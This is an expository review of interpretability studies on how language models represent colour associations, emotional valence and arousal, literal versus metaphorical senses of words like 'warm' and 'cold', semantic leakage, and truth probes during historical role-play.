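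Nadler and Guilbeault conclude that language alone doesn't fully explain how people reason about colour. The painters' results support this. The comparison with colour-blind people is weaker evidence, because most of them see some colours. Guilbeault himself argues in AIhub's *Statistical or embodied?* (2026) that they draw on their limited colour vision and their experience of emotions.

The study is weaker evidence about language models in general, because GPT-3.5 is several generations old and a newer model might have no difficulty with a phrase like "a burgundy meeting". But GPT-3.5's failures do show that a model can stably associate a word with a colour without being able to reason with that association.

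### Red for rising and red for falling

The meaning of a colour can also depend on local convention. Chinese stock market screens usually show rising prices in red and falling prices in green, and American ones do the reverse, so "Red means that the price went up" is true in Shanghai and false in New York.

This makes share prices a good test of whether a model treats a colour code as a convention. Suppose a user says that a share "closed in red" and asks whether it rose or fell. A model that has learned both conventions should answer according to the market, whereas one that relies on a general link between red and bad news would answer that the share fell in both cities. The language of the question should make no difference, but it might in practice, since GPT-4 divided the same colours into different categories when Marjieh and colleagues asked in Russian instead of English.

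Fukushima, Eshita and Fukuhara (2024), in *Advancements and limitations of LLMs in replicating human color-word associations*, compared the associations of models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o with those of Japanese people. Such a study can show how well a model matches one population. The share-price question is harder because a model has to represent two opposite colour codes and apply the right one.

### Valence and arousal in the activations

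One of Spence's explanations for correspondences is that two things go together because they evoke the same emotion. A model could link blue with sadness in a similar way if it represented how pleasant or unpleasant each one is. Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how calm or excited a person feels). Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, but anger is higher in arousal.

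Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, looked for these two dimensions in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. They asked the models for the emotion in Reddit comments that people had already labelled with emotions, and saved the activations. For every pair of emotions, such as joy and anger, they trained a linear probe to separate the two. They used the probe's accuracy as a distance, so emotions that were easier to separate counted as farther apart.

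On a flat map of these distances, the emotions formed a V, with neutral comments at the point, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant ones along the other. People's ratings of emotion words form a similar V, because strong feelings of either kind tend to be arousing. The match with human ratings was statistically significant in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32.

The maps show only part of how the models separate emotions. Choi and Weber estimated that the differences between emotions in Gemma were spread over about 17 dimensions. Their 20 emotions could span at most 19, so each emotion was almost equally distinct from all the others. Valence and arousal are a real pattern in these distances, but not the main one. The researchers also used only comments that the models had classified correctly, about 19% for Gemma and 14% for Mistral, which were probably the clearest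 examples.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, studied how Llama 3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models represent emotions. For each of 27 emotions, they subtracted the average activations for neutral comments from the average for comments expressing that emotion. They asked the models to rate the valence and arousal of the emotion words, and looked for two directions in the activations that reproduced the ratings. Plotted along these directions, the emotions formed a rough circle, with joy opposite sadness.

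A close match is not very surprising with only 27 emotions to fit. Sun and colleagues ran a better test, of whether the directions work for other words, by comparing them with human ratings of 44,728 English words. In Llama, the correlation was .71 for valence but only .23 for arousal. They suggest that arousal depends more on the situation, which a single word can't convey.

*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) supports this explanation. It compared human ratings of words with the numbers that models assign to those words before the first layer. These numbers correlated with valence ratings at about .5, but with arousal ratings at no more than .18. At a later layer, the correlations rose to .71–.78 for valence and .36–.67 for arousal. A model thus has some information about a word's pleasantness before processing the context.

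Sun and colleagues also steered Llama while it answered 130 emotionally neutral prompts. A separate program rated the valence of the answers from 1 to 5. Steering towards pleasantness raised the rating by up to 0.75, and steering the other way lowered it by up to 0.73. Steering in either direction also made the text more arousing, as expected from the V-shaped relation between valence and arousal in human ratings. The valence direction therefore affects what the model writes, which a probe alone couldn't have shown.

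The pattern found in small open models also appears in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) summarises a study of Claude that used 205,200 short stories about 171 emotions. Valence and arousal were the leading dimensions, and they stayed stable through the middle and late layers.

These experiments don't show that a model feels anything. They also don't show that valence links colours to emotions, because they used emotional texts and ratings of words, not colours paired with emotions. Researchers could test for that link by steering a model along the valence direction and checking whether its choice of colour for a neutral word changes.

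### Emotion words in other languages

If a model's valence direction reflected only English usage, it would be a poor guide to colours and emotions in other languages. In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared English and Chinese in Gemma and Llama models. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Individual features are often easier to interpret than individual activations.

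Wu and colleagues found the features active for emotion words in both English and Chinese, and used them to predict people's ratings of 13,915 English words and 11,310 Chinese words. The shared features predicted the ratings about as well as all the features did. A program trained on English ratings could also predict Chinese ones, and vice versa, though less accurately than within one language. Valence was again easier to predict than arousal.

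*Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure* (Ries, Deas and McKeown, 2026) studied 200 emotion words each from English, French, Spanish and Mandarin. The researchers measured how similar the words' activations were in three models and used a program to group similar words. At first, the words mostly grouped by language. After the researchers removed the similarity due to language alone, 61% to 81% of translation pairs fell into the same group in the middle layers, compared with 16% to 21% expected by chance.

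Some differences between languages remained, and at least one matches what earlier research found in how people use the words. The English word "frustrated" was closest to words such as "annoyed" and "irritated", with "angry" among its five nearest neighbours in all three models. The Spanish "frustrado" was closer to words for discouraged and distressed. A model can therefore share most of its emotional vocabulary across languages and still keep a difference in meaning that a dictionary translation does not show.

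English may have too much influence, however. Ries and colleagues found that for French and Spanish words, but not Mandarin ones, the models' activations fitted the valence of the English translations better than the original French and Spanish ratings. The French result is uncertain because the French ratings didn't come from native speakers. If the same happens with colours, a model reading Spanish might apply associations more typical of English speakers.

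### Colour words in unrelated sentences

Associations become a problem when they affect answers they are irrelevant to. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a", and it continued with "school bus driver". When they changed the first sentence to "He likes green", it continued with "landscape architect". They call this semantic leakage, in which the meaning of a word in the prompt affects the output more than it should.

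They measured leakage by running each prompt with and without the irrelevant word, then using another program to estimate how similar each continuation was to that word. Suppose the model says that the man who likes yellow is a school bus driver and the man in the control prompt is a teacher. The pair scores 1 if "school bus driver" is more similar to "yellow" than "teacher" is, 0 if it is less similar, and 0.5 if they tie. The Leak-Rate is the average score over all pairs, as a percentage. A model without leakage would score 50%, because adding the word would be equally likely to make its continuations more or less similar to that word.

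All 13 models in the study, from the GPT and Llama families, scored above 50%, ranging from 61% to 86% depending on the model and the similarity measure. Llama models trained to follow instructions generally leaked more than the versions without that training. These averages combine colours with animals, food, songs and other topics, so they don't show how strongly colour words leak on their own.

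The Leak-Rate also counts how often a continuation moves towards the word, not how far. A model that always moved slightly towards the word would score higher than one that usually ignored it but sometimes moved much further, for example by mentioning a school bus.

In one example, a woman gives a man "the green light" for a project, and he later sends out invitations in a coloured envelope. GPT-3.5 made the envelope bright green "to match the theme of the project", although the phrase, a colour convention taken from traffic signals, only meant permission here.

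Some of this may not be an error. People usually mention things for a reason, so someone who reads that a man likes yellow and then has to guess his job may assume that the colour matters. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested this explanation by attaching the irrelevant detail to a different person. Their prompts included "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". If models were only making reasonable inferences about one person, what Henry likes should not affect the food they predict for Michael.

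When the two sentences were about different people, all nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, still showed leakage, and four showed more of it. Because the sentences are adjacent, a reader could still suspect a connection between Henry and Michael, but it would be an odd one. An association that spreads from any word in the context explains the result better.

Chen and colleagues found the same effect on judgements about people. The models had to guess the gender of someone who had walked past a place or thing associated with women, such as a cosmetics shop. The models answered "female" 34.8% of the time, compared with 14.2% when the person was just walking down the street.

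Instructions don't reliably stop the leakage. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), seven models received a secret word and had to write a text without revealing it. The word never appeared, but another model could detect its influence on the writing.

Most of these prompts have no correct answer. The prompt doesn't include where the man works, so "school bus driver" is strange but not false, and the model may be using the association only because it lacks other information. A question about the temperature of a red star is different because the model has relevant knowledge that could outweigh the association. Gonen and colleagues mention related research in which a strong association in a question overrides the more relevant part and leads to a wrong answer. If colour words can do this, a few sentences about hot red taps might make a model more likely to answer the star question incorrectly.

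### Coloured text and judgements of sentiment

Vision-language models, which accept both text and images, can also process colour itself. In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested whether the colour of printed words changes how these models judge what the words mean. They made pictures of sentences containing both positive and negative words, such as "excellent" and "terrible", and asked each model whether the text was positive, neutral or negative. They changed only the colour of either the positive or the negative words, using six hues at three strengths.

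They scored a positive answer as 1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1, averaged the scores over 100 short sentences, and subtracted the average for all-black text. A shift of +0.42 could mean that 42 answers changed from neutral to positive, or 21 changed from negative to positive.

| Model | Largest positive shift | Largest negative shift | Range, short sentences | Range, long sentences |
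|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | +0.42 | −0.48 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| IDEFICS2-8B | +0.16 | −0.36 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | +0.06 | −0.06 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | +0.03 | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Qwen2-VL's answers became most positive when the positive words were green or blue, and most negative when the negative words were red. The two LLaVA models' answers barely changed.

These extremes have two possible explanations. Red may make a word seem worse, or any colour may make a word stand out from the black text around it. Either effect would make a red "terrible" push the answer down. The most informative comparison is therefore between different colours on the same words. If only emphasis mattered, a red "excellent" should push the answer up about as much as an equally noticeable green one. However, the colours in this experiment weren't equally noticeable, because Ide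 and colleagues set their strength by computer colour values rather than by how different they look.

If the red effect is a real association, it is closer to the American colour code for share prices than to the Chinese one, even though Alibaba, a Chinese company, developed Qwen. But the sentences were in English, and in many countries teachers mark mistakes in red and error messages appear in red, so the effect is weak evidence of how the model would interpret a Chinese stock chart.

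The long sentences had all the positive words in one half and all the negative words in the other. Qwen2-VL now always gave the answer that matched the second half, and colour had no effect. IDEFICS2 usually followed the first half, but colour affected it even more than before. A model can be very sensitive to colour in one layout and unaffected by it in another, so finding no effect in a single test format doesn't establish that colour never affects the model.

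Ide and colleagues then looked for the effect in CLIP, which places pictures and texts in a shared space. They drew single words in different hues and measured where the pictures fell between pairs of opposites, much as Alper and Averbuch-Elor had done for round and spiky. Changing a word's hue moved it along a valence axis and, to a lesser extent, a temperature axis.

The valence result only partly matches the models' answers. In CLIP, words were most positive around green and least positive around blue, but blue was among the colours that made Qwen2-VL's answers most positive. The LLaVA models barely reacted to colour even though they process images with a version of CLIP, so a shift in the part of a model that processes images evidently doesn't have to affect its answer. The LLaVA models may also have seemed stable because they read the pictures poorly. They and IDEFICS2 scored very low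 on a separate test with questions about printed passages.

The temperature axis is the most relevant to the question about red stars, but it measures how close a picture of a word is to descriptions of hot or cold things. The printed word has no temperature for the model to get wrong. A shift along this axis shows that CLIP associates hue with temperature, but doesn't show whether that association would change an answer about a star.

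All four models that Ide and colleagues tested are small, open and from 2024, so larger or newer ones may behave differently. The task also made it easy for colour to have an effect, because a sentence that calls something both excellent and terrible has no obviously correct label, and even a weak association can determine which one the model picks. A model that has learned the physics has a much clearer answer to whether a blue star is hotter than a red one. Researchers could test whether colour still affects that answer by printing the question with "red star" and "blue star" in black, in matching colours and in swapped colours.

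## Literal and metaphorical uses of warm, cold and bright

"Warm" can describe coffee, a welcome or a shade of orange, but it refers to temperature only when it describes the coffee. A language model starts with the same token in all three cases and must use context to distinguish the meanings. If it used one representation for all of them, a temperature probe would also score a friendly welcome and an orange wall as hot, and a researcher could mistake figurative language for a claim about physical heat.

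"Warm welcome" is the easiest case to classify, because "warm" is a metaphor there and no temperature reading could make it false. "Warm colour" is harder, since it has become a standard label that people apply without thinking of heat. Researchers have mostly compared literal uses, as in "warm coffee", with clearly metaphorical ones, as in "warm welcome". GPT-3.5 could explain a familiar colour metaphor such as "a very pink party", but finding out whether it represents the two senses of a word separately requires experiments on its activations.

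### Swapping part of a sentence's activations

In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) asked open models to label short sentences, such as "The coffee is warm" and "The welcome is warm", as literal or metaphoric. Their largest dataset had 8,591 adjective-noun pairs from eight domains: clarity, depth, light, strength, substance, taste, temperature and texture. The seven models they went on to study labelled between 80% and 91% of the pairs correctly.

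The researchers first used activation patching to find where the label comes from. They copied activations between a run on a prompt containing "The skin is dry" and a run on one containing "The wit is dry". The label changed most when they copied activations at the noun, at the end of the prompt, or at the full stop after the sentence together with the word before it. The first two effects were expected, because the prompts differ only in the noun and the model produces its answer at the end. A full stop has no meaning by itself, so its activations probably summarise the sentence, as they seemed to in Marks and Tegmark's experiments on truth.

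Ordinary patching replaces all the activations at a position, including those that have nothing to do with metaphor. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a more selective method called distributed alignment search. It looks for a subspace, a small set of directions at right angles to one another, where swapping only a sentence's position along those directions is enough to change the answer. The search gradually adjusts the directions, but not the model, until the swap changes the answer as often as possible. A direction can combine many activations, so the method can find a property that no single activation represents.

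In Li and colleagues' version, the new activations are

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{patched}} = \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{R}\mathbf{R}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{R}\mathbf{R}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{target}}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ holds the activations at the full stop, the columns of $\mathbf{R}$ are the directions, and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{target}}$ holds activations from sentences of the other kind. Multiplying by $\mathbf{R}\mathbf{R}^{\top}$ keeps only the part that lies in the subspace. The formula therefore replaces that part of the sentence's activations with the same part from sentences of the other kind.

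Suppose a model had three activations per token and the search found a single direction, $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. A literal sentence has activations $(2, 1, 5)$, so its position along the direction is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$. Metaphorical sentences average 6. To move the sentence from 2 to 6, add the direction four times:

$$(2, 1, 5) + 4 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (4.4, 4.2, 5)$$

The third activation stays at 5, as does everything else at right angles to the direction.

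Llama 8B has 4,096 activations per token, and Li and colleagues changed them along only 16 directions. When they trained one subspace on all eight domains together, this change flipped the label of 79% of held-out examples in Llama 8B and 81% in Gemma 9B. In the other five models, the share flipped ranged from 64% for Llama 70B to 84% for Qwen 72B.

A search of this kind can succeed even in a model that has learned nothing. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports success rates above 80% in models with random weights when the search could bend the activation space in arbitrary ways. Li and colleagues avoided that problem by using only straight directions. Geiger and colleagues found that even straight directions can manipulate an untrained network if its layers are far larger than its input. Testing on held-out sentences, as Li and colleagues did, gives some protection against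 this.

### Results by domain

Li and colleagues also trained a subspace on each domain alone to find out whether models represent metaphor in general or have a separate representation for each domain. The table gives the share of labels flipped in Gemma 9B.

| Domain | General subspace | General subspace, 255 training examples | Domain's own subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
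| Strength | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Taste | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Texture | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Temperature | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Substance | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Clarity | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Light | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

The general subspace outperformed each domain's own subspace, as it did in the other six models. Li and colleagues conclude that they found a general concept of metaphor. But the general subspace had more training examples, so they retrained it in Gemma 9B on only 255 examples, the number available in the smallest domain. It still did at least as well as the domain's own subspace in six domains, but it did worse in temperature and light, the domains of "warm", "cold" and "bright". Part of that gap may come from the amount of data, because temperature's and light's own subspaces were probably trained on more than 255 examples.

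The result for temperature also depends heavily on the model. The general subspace flipped 90% of temperature labels in Qwen 72B but only 24% in the similarly large Llama 70B. Because the general subspace was trained on other temperature examples, none of these comparisons shows that it would work in a domain absent from its training data.

A simpler experiment gives better evidence of a general distinction between metaphorical and literal language. It steered models along the difference between the average metaphorical and the average literal sentence. In Llama 8B, a direction taken from noun sentences, such as "The book is a puzzle", moved literal adjective sentences 0.67 of the way towards the label "metaphoric", while the direction taken from adjective sentences moved them only 0.47 of the way. In the reverse test, the adjective direction moved literal noun sentences 0.25 of the way.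 Directions from logistic regression had almost no effect in Llama 8B, much as in Marks and Tegmark's experiment, but in the two Gemma models they often worked better than the difference of means.

### Steering a model's explanations

A label is only one word, so Li and colleagues also tested whether the subspace affects longer answers. They asked models, for example, what "icy" means in "The pavement was icy", and changed the activations at every word of the answer. To get much effect, they had to make the change five times as strong as for the labels. Depending on the model and the method, 12% to 52% of literal explanations then became metaphorical, but only 3% to 28% of metaphorical ones became literal. Another language model classified the answers, and its classifications matched those of one of the researchers on 79 of 100.

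Llama 8B normally explained "icy" pavement as "extremely cold and slippery". After steering, it wrote "extremely cold and unfriendly". The judge counted this answer as metaphorical, although steering had added a social meaning without removing the physical one. Another steered answer described a heated washer as having a high temperature "often due to strong emotions". In these examples, the models confused the two senses only after steering pushed their activations towards metaphor.

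Li and colleagues suggest that steering towards the literal meaning is harder because a welcome with a temperature is harder to imagine than coffee with a warm personality. The task probably matters too, since the model had to explain the phrase it was given and couldn't replace it.

### Where cold, sharp, bright and heavy lead

In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) reached a different conclusion with Phi-2, a small open model. He ran two closely matched prompts, subtracted one prompt's last-token activations from the other's, and applied the logit lens to the difference. The subtraction cancels much of what the prompts have in common, such as a tendency to continue with "not" or "more".

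The literal prompt for "cold" described ice in a bucket and ended with "The temperature was", while the metaphorical prompt described a reception at a party and ended with "The atmosphere was". The table lists some of the words that stood out at layer 24 for this pair and three others.

| Adjective | Literal subject | Words on the literal side | Metaphorical subject | Words on the metaphorical side |
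|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | ice | Celsius, Fahrenheit | a reception | tense, mood |
| sharp | a razor | blade, stainless | a review | sarcastic, condescending |
| bright | a spotlight | blinding, intensity | a class | gifted, grades |
| heavy | a barbell | load, exert | a room | gloomy, bleak |

"Cold" and "heavy" led to words about emotion, "sharp" to social tone and "bright" to intelligence. Tuomi also tested whether the directions affect what Phi-2 writes. He computed the direction for "cold" from three pairs of sentences and added it to a fourth, which moved the model's likely next words from emotion to temperature. Subtracting it moved them the other way. When he pushed the prompt about the cold reception towards the literal meaning, Phi-2 continued it with "below freezing". "Sharp" and "bright" needed twice the normal strength to reach their literal domains. "Heavy" never did, and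 Phi-2 still continued the prompt about the room's heavy mood with "too dark for the party".

Tuomi concludes that metaphor in Phi-2 is a set of links between particular domains, and that no single feature marks a use as figurative. If there were such a feature, the literal direction from "cold" should also push "sharp" towards its literal sense, as in a sharp razor rather than a sharp review. When he added that direction at three times its normal strength, the model continued "The tone was" with "below zero". Similarly, adding the direction from "sharp" made the model describe a cold atmosphere as "sharp and unwelcoming".

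The prompts weaken this argument because they differ in their last noun as well as in their use of the adjective. The direction for "cold" therefore includes the difference between "temperature" and "atmosphere". Adding it strongly enough would probably make any sentence continue with temperature words, whether or not Phi-2 has a general direction for figurative language. A better comparison would use "The atmosphere was" in both prompts, once after a cold reception and once after a hostile one. Both prompts would then describe a social situation, but only one would contain a metaphor.

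The angles between the directions are more informative. The directions for "cold" and "heavy" had a cosine similarity of 0.58, which fits their shared link to emotion, but those for "bright" and "sharp" had a similarity of only 0.03. If each direction had length 1 and they shared one component of length $s$ but were otherwise unrelated, their cosine similarity would be $s^2$, so $s = \sqrt{0.03} \approx 0.17$. Under that assumption, a general figurative component could exist at layer 24, but it would be small compared with the parts specific to each word.

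Tuomi proposes that the representation of a metaphorical use is roughly the literal one plus an offset towards the new domain. In "a cold reception", for example, "cold" would be the literal representation moved towards emotion. He relates this to George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's linguistic theory that people understand one domain in terms of another. Four words in one small model can't establish the idea, but he describes a good test of it, which is to build a direction for emotion from sentences that contain none of these adjectives and check whether adding it to the representation of a literal "cold" or "heavy" produces the metaphorical one.

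### A hot dog need not be hot

Another of Tuomi's experiments shows that a model can represent temperature without using it. Phi-2's representations of "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was" differed at "was" in components for edibility, being a pet and temperature. Tuomi added these components one at a time to the cold-dog prompt at layer 20 and measured whether Phi-2 went on to write about food or an animal.

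Temperature had no effect on whether Phi-2 wrote about a snack or an animal. Edibility and being less of a pet had almost no effect separately, but together they moved 98% of the probability to food. A temperature probe might still score "hot dog" as hot, and it would be detecting something real in the activations. That component might influence Phi-2's answers about how warm the snack is, but Tuomi did not test this.

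### Different networks, different words

Tuomi's method brings up mostly different words in different models. He applied it to five small Pythia models with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. The models' lists of the ten most prominent words had an average overlap of 0.08, where 1 means identical lists. Two lists of ten that share one word score $1/19 \approx 0.05$, and two that share two words score $2/18 \approx 0.11$.

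All five models nevertheless made the same distinctions. On each of four contrasts, including metal that felt extremely hot or extremely cold, the direction favoured words for the right concept over words for its opposite. Another network would probably link a cold reception to emotion through different words, but Tuomi used literal contrasts for this control, not the four metaphors, so this is untested.

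A researcher who looks for "Celsius" in a new model and doesn't find it has learned very little, because the model may still represent the difference between physical cold and unfriendliness. A probe or a steering test would be a better way to detect that difference.

### Why the two results can both be right

Li and colleagues found a subspace that works for metaphors in general, while Tuomi argues that there is no general axis. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a 16-dimensional subspace can contain many separate links. Just as a plane can contain perpendicular directions for "cold" and "bright", the subspace could contain a separate direction for each of the eight domains. It would then flip labels in all eight without representing metaphor in general.

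Geiger and colleagues found something similar in a model that judged whether one sentence implied another. One subspace seemed to represent whether one word's meaning included another's, as "mammal" includes "dog", and swapping it always had the predicted effect. But they could split it almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity, so it held the two words rather than the relation between them. Li and colleagues did not try to split their subspace, so it might likewise hold the adjective and the noun, or the two domains.

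The tasks also differed. Li and colleagues asked for the same two labels in every domain, so a model needed some state that leads to the answer "metaphoric" for both a cold welcome and a bright student. Phi-2 only had to continue a text, for which it needed the right subject. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their subspace may be partly specific to labelling, which would explain why it has less effect on explanations.

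The labelling task probably doesn't explain everything, since steering along the general subspace gave "icy" a social meaning without anyone specifying a new domain. Perhaps a weak general signal favours the figurative reading, and an association specific to the word supplies the meaning. Tuomi's method would then mostly detect that meaning. In Gemma 9B, the general subspace, when trained on only 255 examples, did worse than the subspaces specific to temperature and light. This supports the account only weakly, because the specific subspaces probably had more examples. Researchers could test the account by running both methods on the same model and measuring how much of Tuomi's four directions lies inside Li and colleagues' subspace.

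### When the senses separate

A model seems to begin separating literal from figurative uses of a word in its first few layers. Ghosh and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, studied nouns in four open models. Their 500 pairs of sentences mentioned, among other things, a broken window on the second floor and a "window" into a company's plans. They asked each model how concrete the noun was in its sentence, and trained a small network to predict human concreteness ratings from the model's activations at the end of the question. From about the second layer onwards, the predicted ratings were higher for literal uses than for figurative ones.

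In the middle and later layers, a single direction separated the literal sentence from the figurative one in most pairs. A randomly chosen literal sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen figurative one about 90% of the time. The same direction identified metaphors in existing collections of text, but it did poorly on one set of metonyms, such as "the church" for its members, possibly because the members are about as concrete as the building.

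Ghosh and Jiang also steered models as the models rewrote sentences. Steering raised the number of figurative sentences made literal from 39 to 52 out of 100 to between 67 and 75. Only 9 to 15 of 100 literal sentences became figurative, whereas Li and colleagues had found it easier to move toward metaphor. The difference may come from the tasks, because a model that is free to rewrite a sentence can replace the metaphor with plain words.

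An abstract sense of a word can still be literal. A square root is less concrete than the root of a tree, but "square root" is an ordinary literal term in mathematics. Ghosh and Jiang removed such cases from their sentence pairs. Concreteness would also be of limited use as a measure for colours, since an orange wall is as concrete as a hot stove.

Comparing activations in the last layers can miss a distinction that still affects the model's predictions. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) tested three models on words with unrelated senses, such as "bank", and words with related senses, such as "mouse". The activations for a word's two senses were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved closer together. In Qwen2.5-32B, the median cosine distance was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63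 in the middle layers and 0.42 in the late layers. The model's predictions for the next word, however, kept growing further apart.

When Scott and colleagues swapped the late activations between two sentences, about 95% of the ten most likely next words matched the sentence that the activations came from. The late layers had kept the distinction even though the distance between the activations had shrunk. The pattern was the same for related and unrelated senses. So if the activations for "warm" after "coffee" and after "welcome" are similar near a model's output, that similarity alone isn't evidence that the model has confused the two senses.

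Probes can show a different pattern across layers. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes to identify word senses in Gemma-12B. The probes did worst in the middle layers and no better in the later layers than in the early ones. They had to choose among 1,000 senses of many words, which is a different task from measuring the distance between two senses of one word. With either method, a study of "warm" that examined a single layer could therefore miss the distinction between its literal and metaphorical senses.

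Research on idioms suggests that models can keep a literal reading available while they use the figurative one. Each layer of a model has several attention heads, which draw on earlier tokens in different ways. Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, found heads that are often active across different idioms. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) switched off heads one at a time and found some whose removal made the figurative reading less likely and the literal one more likely. If the same holds for single adjectives, a model processing "a warm welcome" might still represent the physical sense of "warm", and a temperature probe could detect it.

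### A small difference for "cold"

One result points to a closer link between the senses of "cold". In *MoVE*, Yangyan Li (2026) built a model with an extra bank of vectors for each word. At every layer, the model uses the context to set how much of each vector to mix in. Li compared these settings for a word across three sentences, two that used it in the same sense and one that used it in a different sense.

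The settings for "watch" changed more than twice as much between the noun and the verb (0.16) as between two uses of the noun (0.07), even in short sentences. In long passages, the settings for "bank" also changed more between different senses (0.10) than between two uses of the same sense (0.05). For "cold", the change from low temperature to emotional distance was only slightly larger than the change between two sentences about temperature, regardless of length. The difference between "brilliant" meaning bright and "brilliant" meaning intelligent was intermediate, and appeared only with more context.

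The study suggests that the model may treat emotional coldness as an extension of physical coldness, but describes these interpretations as preliminary. They rest on three sentences for each word and length, in one unusual architecture. The extra vectors are also only one part of the model. Even if it used nearly the same vectors for both senses of "cold", the model could still use the noun to tell a cold reception from cold ice, as Phi-2 evidently did.

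### Literal sentences can be false

A model could separate metaphors from literal claims perfectly and still be wrong about stars, because a literal claim can be false.

| | Fits the facts | Does not fit the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | "Blue stars are hotter than red stars." | "Red stars are hotter than blue stars." |
| Metaphorical | "The welcome was warm", when the hosts hugged everyone | "The welcome was warm", when the hosts ignored everyone |

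A direction for metaphor separates the rows of this table, while a truth probe should separate the columns. Li and colleagues' task has only the labels "literal" and "metaphoric", so "The ice is warm" and "The coffee is warm" would both count as literal. The two sentences about stars are also literal, so swapping a metaphor subspace should not change the difference between them.

Conventions don't fit neatly into the metaphorical row either. "The red tap is the hot one" is a literal sentence, but it is true because of a convention. Asking about surface temperature in kelvins avoids the ambiguity of "warm", but a model that treats "red means hot" as a physical fact could still answer that the red star has the higher temperature.

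## False claims that an earlier era believed

Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities could not show whether a truth probe detects what is true or what people commonly believe. Old scientific theories help separate truth from common belief. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, thought that light travels through an invisible substance called the luminiferous aether, an idea modern physics has abandoned. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) is the closest available test of this distinction. It used claims like the aether theory to find out whether a model that plays a historical figure also starts to represent that figure's mistakes as true.

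### Two kinds of falsehood

The researchers chose 15 characters. Ten were real people, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie, Thucydides and Richard Nixon, and five were general types, such as a Renaissance advisor. For each character, a language model wrote 120 short statements of each kind in this table. The table's examples, which come from Sturgeon and colleagues, are for Darwin in about 1882.

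| | Darwin would have accepted it | Darwin would have rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light. | The Sun orbits the Earth. |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection. | The continents drift across the Earth. |

The main comparison is between falsehoods that the earlier era accepted, like the one about the aether, and falsehoods that it rejected, like the one about the Sun. Both kinds are false and cover similar topics, so a probe that responds only to truth should score them alike.

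Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers repeated the main ones on the smaller Qwen 3 8B. They gave the models a character in four ways: a prompt describing the character, up to 32 biographical questions and answers that never name the person, fine-tuning (further training) on 300 in-character answers, and a more thorough method called Open Character Training. It starts with a short description of the character's voice and worldview, trains the model to prefer answers that fit the description, and then trains it on in-character self-descriptions. Llama answered every question about its identity in character when prompted, and 98.4% of them when fine-tuned, so a weak effect on the probe can't be due to a failure to stay in character.

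The truth probe was a logistic regression that the researchers trained on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's collection. Its raw scores have no natural unit, so they rescaled them:

$$\text{calibrated score} = \frac{s - m_{\text{false}}}{m_{\text{true}} - m_{\text{false}}}$$

Here $s$ is a statement's raw score, and $m_{\text{false}}$ and $m_{\text{true}}$ are the average raw scores of false and true statements. If these averages are −4 and 6, a statement with a raw score of −1 has a calibrated score of 0.3. If training raises its raw score to −0.5, its calibrated score becomes 0.35, a lift of 0.05. The calibrated score is a position between the two averages, so 0.3 doesn't mean that the model assigns the statement a 30% probability of being true.

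### Believed then, true now

Without role-play, whether people in the earlier era accepted a false claim made little difference to its truth-probe score. In one comparison, the raw averages were −1.10 for accepted falsehoods, −0.97 for rejected ones and +0.41 for true statements accepted at the time.

The models' activations contain information about what people used to accept. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a second probe to separate accepted from rejected falsehoods, and it was right 95.2% of the time. The cosine similarity between its direction and the truth direction was −0.003, so the two were almost exactly at right angles. Knowing a statement's position along one direction therefore gives almost no information about its position along the other. If models treated conventions the same way, they could also represent "red goes with hot" and "red stars are hotter" along separate directions.

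This evidence has some weaknesses. In a space with thousands of dimensions, any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, so the angle shows only that the two probes measure different things. The second probe may not measure past belief, because the accepted falsehoods were mostly outdated theories and misconceptions, while the rejected ones included invented historical events. A probe could learn to tell these apart without information about who believed what. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn that the truth probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than belief.

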